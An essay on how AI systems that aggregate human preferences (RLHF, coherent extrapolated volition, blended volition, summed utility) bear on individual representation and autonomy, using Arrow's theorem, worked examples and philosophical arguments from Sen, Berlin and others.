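# Individual representation and autonomy when an AI system aggregates human preferences

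## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Preference aggregation means combining many people's wishes into one decision, as elections, markets and committees do. Several proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) would have an AI system find out what people want, combine their wishes and act on the result. Anyone whose wishes go into such a system can ask whether the result still represents her, and whether she still governs her own life. The answers depend on how the system is set up and on what "represents" means, since people use the word in at least four senses.

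### Three arrangements

AI companies already train single models on pooled human feedback, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use a large number of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how desirable any answer is. They then adjust the original model to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this combines everyone's judgments into a single score for each answer, which then applies to everyone. The method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This works where people mostly agree, but it is harder on minorities when views differ.

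A sovereign AI, a more distant prospect, is a superintelligent system that acts on its own goal, with no person or institution directing it. Some proposals would make humanity's combined will that goal. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, in which a superintelligence would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had reflected further. He proposed this partly for reasons of fairness. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) reports that he thought the programmers had no better claim than anyone else to decide what such a system should do. A user who dislikes a chatbot can close it, but she would have no way to opt out of a system able to take over the world.

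People might also merge into one mind, if some future technology linked their brains so closely that memories, wishes and decisions passed freely between them. Like the other two arrangements, this would turn many sets of preferences into one, though no outside system would combine them. After the merger, there may also be no separate person left whose preferences the result could represent, a problem the other two arrangements don't raise.

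### Preferences and the rules that combine them

A person prefers one outcome to another when she ranks it higher, everything considered. A ranking does not show how strong the preference is. Two neighbours may both prefer a library to a swimming pool, although one hardly cares and the other would give up a month's pay for it. Recording this difference requires a utility function, a numerical scale of how strongly a person prefers each outcome. Comparing two people's scales is difficult because it is unclear how many points on one make up for a point on the other.

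An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, ranking or goal. Majority voting and adding up utilities are examples. Social choice theory is the study of these rules. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began it in the 18th century, and it grew rapidly in the 20th with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The theory applies to RLHF because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, anyone who fits a single score to the preferences of people who disagree is using an aggregation rule, even if she thinks of it as statistics.

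### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a town has money for a library, a park or a pool, and three residents rank them like this:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library | Park | Pool |
| 2 | Park | Pool | Library |
| 3 | Pool | Library | Park |

Residents 1 and 3 prefer the library to the park, so the library beats the park by two votes to one. The park beats the pool by the same margin, yet the pool beats the library because residents 2 and 3 prefer it. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each resident's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this in 1785. If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes picks the result. The pool wins if the first vote is between the library and the park, while the library wins if the first vote is between the park and the pool.

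Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer rule would avoid the trouble. He looked for a rule that takes people's rankings and returns a collective ranking, and he imposed conditions on it. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always returns a ranking (ties allowed) and never a circle.
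- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, that is, nobody whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five.

The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, or where people's preferences are similar enough in structure. Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters can place the options along one line, such as cost, and each likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite point, then majority voting always yields a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The theorem therefore does not support the political scientist William Riker's 1982 conclusion that government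 by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

One can also give up a condition, and the last of the five is probably the easiest to do without. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have required the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not to depend on where voters placed Ralph Nader, another candidate. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has objected that Nader was hardly irrelevant. Weakening the demand for a ranking helps less. Allan Gibbard found that if one relaxes this demand only for ties and keeps the other conditions, every member of some fixed group has a veto.

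The remaining way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings, such as utilities. Arrow rejected this because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. An AI system that could measure how strongly people care would still not answer his objection, because it would need a common unit for comparing one person with another.

The theorem is also limited here because its conditions concern only whether the collective ranking is coherent and minimally responsive to what people want. None of them requires that a group that loses one vote ever win another.

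### What designers decide before anyone's preferences count

Baum, who works on catastrophic risks, begins at an earlier step than Arrow. He argues that the designers of any AI system that follows society's views must first make three choices: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

Giving standing to "everyone" leaves open whose preferences the system should count. About a quarter of the people alive are under 15, and most elections exclude them. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and a system that gives standing only to the living may neglect their interests. If AI systems have standing, someone can make enough copies of them to outvote all humans.

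People's views are hard to measure because each person may not have one consistent set of them. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her behaviour will speed, while one that follows her opinion of how people ought to drive will save energy, and either could reflect her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 attempts to measure how heavily people discount the future, with results ranging from minus 6 per cent (later gains count for more than present ones) to infinity (later gains count for nothing). Part of that spread comes from the things measured, such as money in some studies and health in others, but much of it seems to come from the method.

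On aggregation, he adds two cases to Condorcet's circle. First, some people hold values that they refuse to trade off against anything else, and two such values can conflict. Second, an aggregation rule can take effect without anyone intending to adopt it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, updated itself from its conversations, so the people who talked to it most had, in effect, the most votes, and they taught it obscenities.

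Baum thinks the designers cannot leave all three choices to the system, because any process for deciding whose views count has to start with somebody's views. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that society has many aggregate views rather than one, and that which one the system arrives at depends on the three choices.

The conclusion seems right for questions on which people differ, and Baum grants that the method of aggregation makes no difference where everybody agrees. But it doesn't follow that all the choices are equally arbitrary. As Baum's own remarks on Tay suggest, a rule that gives each person one vote is easier to defend to the people it binds than one that rewards the most talkative. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose that a public deliberative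 council with expert advice might set the weight of each group's preferences. This has some value because it takes the decision away from the developers, though someone still has to decide who sits on the council.

### One hundred people and ten questions

The discussion below uses an example with 100 people and ten public questions, such as where a road goes or what the schools teach. Each question has two possible answers, A and B, and the AI system's choice applies to everyone. On every question, the same 60 people want A and the same 40 want B. Each person cares equally about all ten questions unless otherwise stated.

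One of the 40, Ruth, also wants her own house to have no AI assistant in it. Most of the others would mildly prefer every house to have one, because assistants call the fire brigade.

The preferences in this population don't form a circle, because each question has only two answers and a majority with identical preferences is as consistent as a single person. The 40 may have other complaints, but they can't object that the result is incoherent.

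### Four senses of representation

In the weakest sense, a person is represented if her preferences are among the system's inputs. Someone represented in this way may still be unable to affect the result. According to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*, from 1958 until 1972 France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries supplied exactly 11. Luxembourg's vote was counted on these proposals but could never change the result, because the other five countries each had an even number of votes and their support always came to an even total.

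AI development offers a looser parallel. People who solve CAPTCHA puzzles or post online reviews supply training data but typically have no meaningful influence over the design of the system that uses it, as Bachmann and colleagues note.

A second sense is influence. A person has influence if, in at least some cases, a change in her preferences would move the result in the direction she wants. She can have as much influence as anyone else and still lose every time. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) describes an imaginary jurisdiction of 2,000,001 white and 1,000,000 black voters that regularly votes on white supremacy, always along racial lines. All votes have equal weight, but the black voters lose every time. They still have the same voting power as the white voters under the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, a standard measure of the probability that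 one person's vote decides the result if everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh disagrees. He argues that a member of a lasting majority has more power because he can count on others who are disposed to act with him. Ingham and Kolodny reply that his power depends on what would happen if he alone voted differently while the past stayed the same, and in that case the other whites would still carry the vote. They compare him to a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain reliably follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

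The reply is persuasive about individual power. If it holds, the minority's objection must rest on something else. In this case, much of the objection is that the policy is oppressive, which it would be even if it passed only once. But the 40 in the small population lose on all ten questions about roads and schools, and they too seem to have a complaint, though nobody is oppressed. They lack representation in a third sense, a fair share of the outcome. People disagree about what makes a share fair. One answer is proportional representation, which would give a group with shared preferences a share of the outcome that matches its share of the population, here four questions in ten.

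Suppose the 40 get their four questions, and the system then puts an assistant in every house. Ruth has been counted, she has as much influence as anyone, and her group has its share, but she has still lost what she cared about. The other 39 are no help to her, because they agree with her about roads and schools but not about her house. She lacks control over her own affairs, which is the fourth sense of representation. This sense presupposes a personal sphere, a set of choices about a person's own life that should be hers to settle. A person can also have this control without the other three. For example, a foreign resident in a liberal country may run her own life as she likes but have no vote.

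### Autonomy and satisfaction

Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own reasons. It seems to require more than things going as a person would have chosen, so an AI system that predicted her choices well and acted on its predictions might still not secure it. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen 2005) gives an example that supports this. A woman named Natasha decides, after some thought, to go out for the evening. The authorities would plainly violate her freedom if they forced her to stay at home. They would also violate it if they ordered her to go out, even though she would have gone anyway.

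Sen accounts for this by separating two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person can do or get, and the process aspect concerns how that comes about, including whether she makes the choice herself. Forcing Natasha to polish other people's shoes would damage both aspects, while forcing her to go out would mainly damage the process aspect. The distinction also applies where no one is coerced. Women tend to outlive men if both receive equal care, so a health service could equalise lifespans by treating women less well for the same illnesses. Sen thinks the unfairness of that treatment could reasonably outweigh the more equal result.

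A defender of preference satisfaction could reply that Natasha may want to go out by her own choice, and that the order leaves this fuller preference unsatisfied. Sen leaves some room for this reply, since he allows that a person's opportunities may include the chance to choose freely. But the reply treats her claim to choose as one more wish for the system to weigh by its strength. If enough other people mildly want her to do as she is told, their wishes may together outweigh hers. The reply also gives the wrong result for someone who no longer cares who makes her decisions. It implies that she loses nothing when others make them all, even though she does not then govern her own life.

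The same can happen to Ruth. Suppose the system correctly predicts that she would refuse an assistant and therefore forbids her to have one. Her house is as she wants it, but she did not make the decision, and if she changes her mind next year, the system will again decide for her. Philosophers who write about domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, would object to the system having that power even if it never used it.

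## Stated wishes and idealised wishes

Before a system can give weight to Ruth's wishes, its designers have to decide what counts as her wishes. They could use what she says she wants, what her choices reveal, or what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it longer. These may differ. Ruth refuses to have an assistant at home, but she asks her sister's assistant about the trains. If she knew how many people assistants had saved from house fires, she might want one.

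### What people say and what they choose

Asking people is the most direct method, but they may answer from false beliefs, or exaggerate in order to get their way. Economists therefore often infer preferences from choices, and much of machine learning does the same. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, which allows for mistakes. The probability that a person picks option c is

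P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from the option and β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the closer she comes to always choosing the best option. If having no assistant is worth 2 to Ruth, having one is worth 1 and β is 1, the model predicts that she will refuse an assistant about 73 per cent of the time.

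The same choices fit a very different Ruth. Suppose having an assistant is worth 2 to her and having none is worth 1, but her β is minus 1, so that she tends to pick what she likes less. She too refuses 73 per cent of the time. We reject this explanation because of what we already assume about people, since her choices alone can't rule it out. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule it out either. The model also treats people's errors as noise, but they are systematic. For example, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

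### How CEV idealises a wish

Both methods can preserve a person's mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a friend who asks you to bring her orange juice from the refrigerator, where you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think she would have asked for it if she had known what was there.

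Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under better conditions. The 2004 paper names four such conditions:

- She knows more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- She thinks faster, or for longer, and so finds better ways to get what she wants.
- She is more the person she wishes she were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but the real cause is hatred, which Fred himself thinks is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
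- She has "grown up farther together" with other people, so the prediction includes their influence on her.

Arbital's version extrapolates an individual's wishes in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

Yudkowsky offers three admittedly makeshift measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, the conclusion would seem obvious to her, but only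 after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. If one look at the fire statistics would change Ruth's mind, her wish for an assistant is at a short distance.

### Where idealised wishes disagree

"Coherence" is Yudkowsky's term for strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. The strength of a wish matters as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He also wanted the system to be slower to steer people towards something than to keep them from it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thought this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify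 stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

On Arbital's account, the system should ignore matters on which people's extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. For example, if people agree that they do not want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If extrapolated wishes did not agree on anything, even the paperclips, the designers should suspect their method of extrapolation. The 2004 paper says that a young system facing too much spread and muddle should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down.

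The same approach applies to a person whose own preferences conflict. On a pizza, she might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, which is a Condorcet cycle within one person. One sensible way to help her is to let her choose her own toppings and make sure the pizza is safe to eat.

### The case that CEV protects individuals

These features are some reason to think that CEV respects individuals. A system that acts only on broad agreement has no mandate to manage the details of anyone's life. Yudkowsky suggests that it might set a few background rules, simple enough for people to learn, rather than try to perfect each life. He also thinks humanity should not be stuck with the values of one period. An example on Arbital is of the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to promote glorious death in battle. Extrapolation would give the Greeks, and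 us, a way to correct mistakes not yet recognised.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) counts everyone alive, including young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, and gives the programmers no larger vote than anyone else. Equal votes make CEV easier to agree on in advance, because nobody can easily persuade the others that only her own values should count. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that equal weights would take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so other weightings might prevent conflict better.

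Arbital's account also qualifies the equality. It proposes using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, to accept or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the system tries again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the second result is also rejected, the system shuts down safely. The contributors couldn't edit the outcome, but only they could veto it. The veto is meant to guard against a majority whose idealised wishes turn out to be monstrous, such as a wish to own artificial people as slaves.

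Leaving disagreements alone protects people less than it seems to, because some disagreements have to be settled. If the 60 and the 40 still disagree about the road after extrapolation, a route must still be chosen. A system that stays out leaves that choice to the existing procedure, and under majority rule the 60 win again. Restraint helps Ruth more, since her house needs no collective decision, but only if the system counts her refusal as enough disagreement to hold back. Yudkowsky's rule lets a strong minority counter a weak majority, but it doesn't specify how strong one person's wish must be to counter 99 mild ones. One version of CEV combines people's idealised wishes through a process like parliamentary bargaining, which might give strong minorities more weight.

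### Overruling the actual person

The main objection to CEV from autonomy does not depend on any malfunction. It runs as follows:

1. CEV acts on what people would want after extrapolation, which may not be what they want now.
2. On some matters a person would reject her idealised wish even after someone explained it to her.
3. On a matter within her personal sphere, she governs her own life only if her present judgment settles it.
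4. CEV does not guarantee that her present judgment will settle any such matter.
5. CEV can therefore take away her control over her own affairs even when it works as intended.

Yudkowsky would accept most of this. In his idea of medium distance, he concedes that a person may need years of education before she agrees with her idealised wish. He also declines to build any inalienable rights into the starting design. He argues that programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He considers it a real possibility that an extrapolated 80 per cent would vote to disenfranchise the other 20.

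The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a person's present judgment must decide the outcome. Fred's request for box A suggests that it need not, because handing him an empty box would hardly honour his autonomy. But as Yudkowsky notes, one could also open the boxes and let him look. When a person would agree once she heard the facts, telling her usually achieves the better outcome and leaves the decision to her. It is harder to know what to do when she hears the facts and still refuses.

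Between humans, Yudkowsky thinks the matter is settled if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. He thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions. If a genie warned Fred that a wish was deadly and then granted it on his orders, Yudkowsky would not consider that help. This is a fair point about fatal mistakes, and better prediction removes part of the case against meddling. But in Sen's example, the authority that ordered Natasha to go out predicted her choice perfectly and still violated her freedom.

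Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gives the classic warning about this kind of reasoning. It distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, being one's own master. On the positive view, someone gripped by a passion she would rather be rid of is unfree, even if nobody stands in her way (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Positive and Negative Liberty*). Berlin did not reject positive freedom, but he thought it easy to abuse. Once we divide a person into a "real" self that wants what is rational and an actual self that does not, someone else can claim to speak for the real one. Instead of saying that he is forcing her for her own good, he can then say that he isn't forcing her at all, because her real self has already consented. Berlin also warned that the "real" self may be identified with a nation or a church whose will supposedly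 includes hers.

CEV avoids the worst of this problem in one respect. Yudkowsky says it would have no moral authority, and that someone who disagreed with it would have no duty to change her mind, so he need not pretend that Ruth consents to an assistant she is refusing. But he also says an advantage of CEV is that humanity never hands its destiny to an outside god. People's present decisions count for something, though the predictable horror of their future selves may outweigh them, and people get a direct vote only when they have grown wise enough to handle it. Until then, the claim that humanity is in charge depends on treating the extrapolated will as humanity's own, a step Berlin distrusted.

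Two further details make his warning more pressing. Yudkowsky thinks it would harm people if the system argued with them or showed them its reasoning, since they might come to depend on it for their philosophy. If the system overruled Ruth, it would therefore not tell her why, even if the reason were easy to explain. Yudkowsky also says the system extrapolates the will of a population, and the result may not match any individual's best decision. So in overruling her, it might not even be following the wishes of her own idealised self.

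Before finishing the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky moved the safeguards that made the system slow to approve changes out of the core design, and treated them as features that humanity might later choose. He feared that a starting design full of compromises would be too hard to improve. He gives a similar reason for not beginning with a system that fulfils each person's volition separately. He argues that a collective system could later become an individual one, but not the reverse, so any mistake in an individual system's ground rules would be permanent. An individual system might also let infants develop as their present minds would direct, and they might never become recognisably human.

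This is a good argument against fixing a complete libertarian order in advance, but a weaker one against a provisional rule that adults settle what happens in their own homes, which a later system could revise. Starting collectively may also be irreversible for those who lose by it, because a majority that takes away Ruth's say need not return it. When a questioner pressed him on this, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who previews the outcome and can only approve or stop it. The Last Judge might prevent a catastrophe, but would be unlikely to stop the whole project to preserve one woman's say over her house.

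### Several idealised selves

Berlin's warning concerns who may speak for the real self, but there may also be no single real self. Suppose Ruth first hears about the fires and becomes sympathetic to assistants, so that when she later hears how people come to depend on them, the danger seems manageable. If she hears about dependence first, she may come to value doing things for herself and see the fires as a reason to buy a smoke alarm. She hears the same arguments and facts in both cases but ends with different wishes. Years of reflection would contain many such forks, so whoever chose the order would partly be choosing her values.

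Yudkowsky can use the idea of spread to reply that a good system would extrapolate a range of possible Ruths, act only where most of them agree, and keep her options open elsewhere. He also allows that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he would accept any that gave people a good world to live in. An outcome also does not have to be uniquely right to be far better than extinction.

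These replies defend the outcome better than they defend the claim to represent people. If half of the possible Ruths want an assistant, a system that installs one may give her a pleasant life, but we can't say that it is doing what she would want. If it acts only on what nearly all of them share, it will stay closer to her will but have less to act on. Corrections of plain fact, such as which box holds the diamond, would probably hold whatever order the arguments came in, but much of the moral growth that Yudkowsky hopes for might not.

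### Whether preferences are the right thing to represent

Tan and colleagues question whether a system should aim at preferences at all, even informed ones. They argue that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose, by weighing values such as freedom and security. Sometimes these values can't be measured on a single scale. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may have to weigh political freedom against material security and find that neither option is better. A system that uses a utility function to rank the options anyway attributes to her a preference she doesn't have.

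Better information doesn't remove the difficulty, because values can change without anyone learning anything. People's values drift, or change as they adopt new ways of life, or adapt to oppressive conditions until they no longer want what they can't have. The later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one, so a system that follows informed preferences has no reason to choose between them. Tan and colleagues also say it is far from clear how to put coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) into practice.

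A defender of CEV could answer that this criticism applies more to systems that learn from choices than to Yudkowsky's proposal. CEV is supposed to take into account which of her desires a person would want counted, and it includes her moral reasoning and her hopes of becoming better. It should therefore exclude a preference that she formed under oppression and would disown on reflection. This answer works if reflection leads to a clear result. It fails if two later selves each endorse their own values, because reflection then doesn't settle which values to count, and the order of arguments caused the same problem.

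Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles instead of preferences. A good assistant, for example, would help someone facing a hard choice to understand it, without pretending to know the best option. When a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its standards. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair standard could give the copyright holders a veto. People can each run their own system when it barely affects anyone else, so they need not agree about everything.

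This seems closer to what Ruth wants, since it starts from what she may decide and does not need a theory of her deepest wishes. But Tan and colleagues allow that where people have not reached an agreement, a system could follow the norms they would accept. Someone has to predict what Ruth would accept, which brings back part of the problem with extrapolation. This prediction is probably easier, though, because people can agree on a rule for living together without agreeing on how to rank every outcome.

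### Blending actual wishes

Another alternative still seeks a common will but drops the extrapolation. In *Coherent aggregated volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed deriving an AI system's goals from people's actual wishes, combined into a consistent and compact whole. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, later proposed coherent blended volition, in which people with different views work towards a combination that keeps what matters most to each and that they can accept as their own.

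Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, distinguishes blending people's preferences from averaging them. Tang thinks each person has their own irreducible set of preferences, and that extrapolating these will only drive people further apart. In Tang's view, the aim should be a way to "live and let live" that people in each local setting can recognise as the obvious one.

The advantage over CEV is that Ruth can refuse. Nobody has to guess whether a wiser Ruth would have agreed, and if she is wrong about the fires, her neighbours can tell her and ask again. But agreement among actual people has weaknesses that Yudkowsky wanted to escape. People may agree out of ignorance or fatigue, or because the AI system running the discussion is good at persuading them. Requiring everyone to accept the blend lets a few people hold out for more than their share, while requiring only a majority leaves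 the minority unprotected. Infants can't take part. A superintelligence facing an emergency might also have no time to ask billions of people, and predicting what they would want is most useful in that case.

Among the 100 people, "live and let live" would let Ruth keep her house as it is. The ten public questions are harder because there is no option between A and B. The 60 and the 40 could agree to divide the questions between them, but the 60 have little reason to give up questions they would win by majority vote, unless they think the division is fair or need the 40's consent.

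## Majority rule, summed utility and bargaining compared

Money is easier to divide than the ten public questions, which each had only two answers. Suppose the same 100 people share a fund, and A and B are two ways to spend it, such as on sports grounds and on concerts. Let x be the share that the AI system spends on A. Each person's utility is the share spent on what she wants, so it is x for each of the 60 who prefer A and 1 − x for each of the 40 who prefer B. This assumes that each extra pound is worth as much to her as the one before.

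### Majority rule

Each of the 60 wants x to be as large as possible, so spending everything on A beats any other division by 60 votes to 40. A voting rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it chooses the option that would beat every other option one-on-one, whenever such an option exists. The vote on the library, the park and the pool had no such option, but here it is spending everything on A, so any rule that meets the criterion leaves the 40 with nothing.

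Thomas Cederborg describes a much worse case in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He imagines a powerful AI that works out what billions of people would want on reflection, then picks outcomes that meet the Condorcet criterion. Suppose 51 per cent of them agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice", other things equal, if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Hurting them wins every one-on-one vote by 51 to 49, so the AI does it. This happens even if the majority hardly cares, because votes don't record how strongly people feel. Letting people vote on gambles as well as definite outcomes doesn't help, because the majority would choose the "gamble" in which it is certain to get its way.

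Voters in ordinary politics rarely face such a choice. Persecuting nearly half the country would probably start a civil war, and people who barely care about the persecution won't risk one. Elected officials also have limited powers, and courts and other institutions check them. Cederborg argues that the risk of war and these limits protect the minority, rather than the voting rule itself. If an AI could carry out the persecution without harm or risk to the majority, even a very weak wish for it would be enough.

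The case depends on a majority that agrees about everything. If two of every 51 members objected to cruelty, the plan would lose by 49 to 51. One may also hope that few people would still want this after reflection. But Cederborg expects capable AI to help majorities coordinate, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. And the 40 lose the whole fund even though their neighbours wish them no harm.

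### Summed utility

Adding up utilities takes strength of feeling into account. If 51 people would each gain 0.01 from hurting the other 49, who would each lose 100, hurting them would lower the total by about 4,900, so the system would not choose it.

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present his theorem with three assumptions:

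- Each person's evaluation of gambles follows expected utility theory. She values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The collective evaluation of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good collectively, and if it is also better for someone, it is better collectively. Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle.

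Harsanyi proved that the collective evaluation must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The proof can be illustrated with two people who might each win a prize. In one gamble, a fair coin decides whether both win or neither does. In another, the coin decides which of them wins. Each person has an even chance of winning in either gamble, so if each cares only about her own prize, both are indifferent between the gambles. By the Pareto principle, the gambles are then equally good collectively. The collective evaluation also values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, so the value of "both win" plus the value of "neither wins" must equal the value of "only the first wins" plus the value of "only the second wins". If we set the value of "neither wins" at zero, the value of both winning is the sum of the values of each winning alone.

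Someone who dislikes inequality could reject the middle step, because the two people end up equal when the coin decides for both together, while the other gamble always leaves one better off than the other. Some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto principle for definite outcomes but not for gambles.

The theorem also leaves the weights open. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that comparisons between people enter through these weights, so Arrow's doubt about such comparisons remains. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, on which it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. Even then, Sen objected, these utilities may not measure well-being, because they also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10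 and the other has none, it is about 3.2. A rule that adds utilities would favour the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both cases.

With equal weights, the total utility from the fund is

60x + 40(1 − x) = 40 + 20x

This total rises until x = 1, where it reaches 60, so the minority again gets nothing. Because the total is a sum of straight lines, no choice of weights makes a compromise the only best division. If the concerts mattered one and a half times as much to each of the 40, every division would have the same total, and if they mattered more than that, the 40 would get the whole fund.

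The result changes if people value each further pound less. If utility is the square root of the share spent on what a person wants, the total is largest at x = 9/13, and the 40 get about 31 per cent of the fund. A defender of summing can say that this is all the equality we need. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* takes this view, warning that our intuitions about distributing good things may mislead us about distributing utility, and that anyone who wants an extra term for equality has to give up an axiom. This is a good reason not to count diminishing returns twice. But summing makes the minority's share depend on how quickly each side's gains from further spending diminish, and if neither side's gains diminish, the 40 get nothing.

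Designers can also maximise summed welfare while limiting the harm to individuals or groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods for doing this and illustrates them with people's preferences on matters such as kidney allocation and chatbot answers. If the limit guaranteed the 40 at least 30 per cent of the fund, the system would set x at exactly 0.7, so whoever chose the limit would have chosen the minority's share.

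### Equal say and the man with one wish

Before adding utilities, a system has to put them on a common scale. The simplest method gives everyone's best option a 1 and everyone's worst a 0. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue against this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, because it gives too much influence to anyone who rates nearly every option as either very good or very bad. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities to give everyone the same variance, a measure of how widely those utilities spread around their average.

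Variance normalization aims to give everyone an equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence on a sum, so the method measures a person's say by how far her utilities lie from complete indifference. On the usual definition of distance, this is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The method was developed mainly for a person unsure which moral theory is true, but its developers think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

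Cederborg applies it to an AI that serves billions of people. One of them, Bob, cares about which successor the AI builds, and he gives the highest utility to one exact design and the lowest to all the others. Ordinary people would find many designs nearly ideal and many others nearly as bad as possible.

Suppose there are n options, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. His average utility is 1/n and his standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. To give him a standard deviation of 1, the system divides by that number, and the gap between his favourite and everything else becomes

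n/√(n − 1) ≈ √n

With a million options, the gap is about 1,000. Ordinary people who like half the options and dislike the other half have utilities of +1 and −1 when the standard deviation is 1, a gap of 2. If they all dislike Bob's option and all like the same alternative, each of them counts 2 against his 1,000, so he outvotes 500 of them. If their utilities are instead evenly spaced from worst to best, the gap between the extremes is about 3.5, and he outvotes 288 people even if his option is the worst for all of them.

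To outvote eight billion people of the half-and-half kind, Bob needs a gap of 16 billion, which requires about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. A design with just 68 yes-or-no details has more options than that. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider two similar methods that measure spread by average distances instead of squared ones. These make the problem worse, because Bob's gap then grows in proportion to n itself.

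The calculation assumes that the system knows everyone's utilities and gives each option equal weight when it measures spread. A designer could reduce Bob's influence by treating similar options as one, but she would then be deciding which differences matter, and Bob would object that she had ignored one that does. Few people, if any, are like Bob, but some might pretend to be. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no method of this kind is immune to lying unless it makes someone a dictator or misses chances to benefit some people without harming others. It also says that the search for a good method had, in a certain sense, failed.

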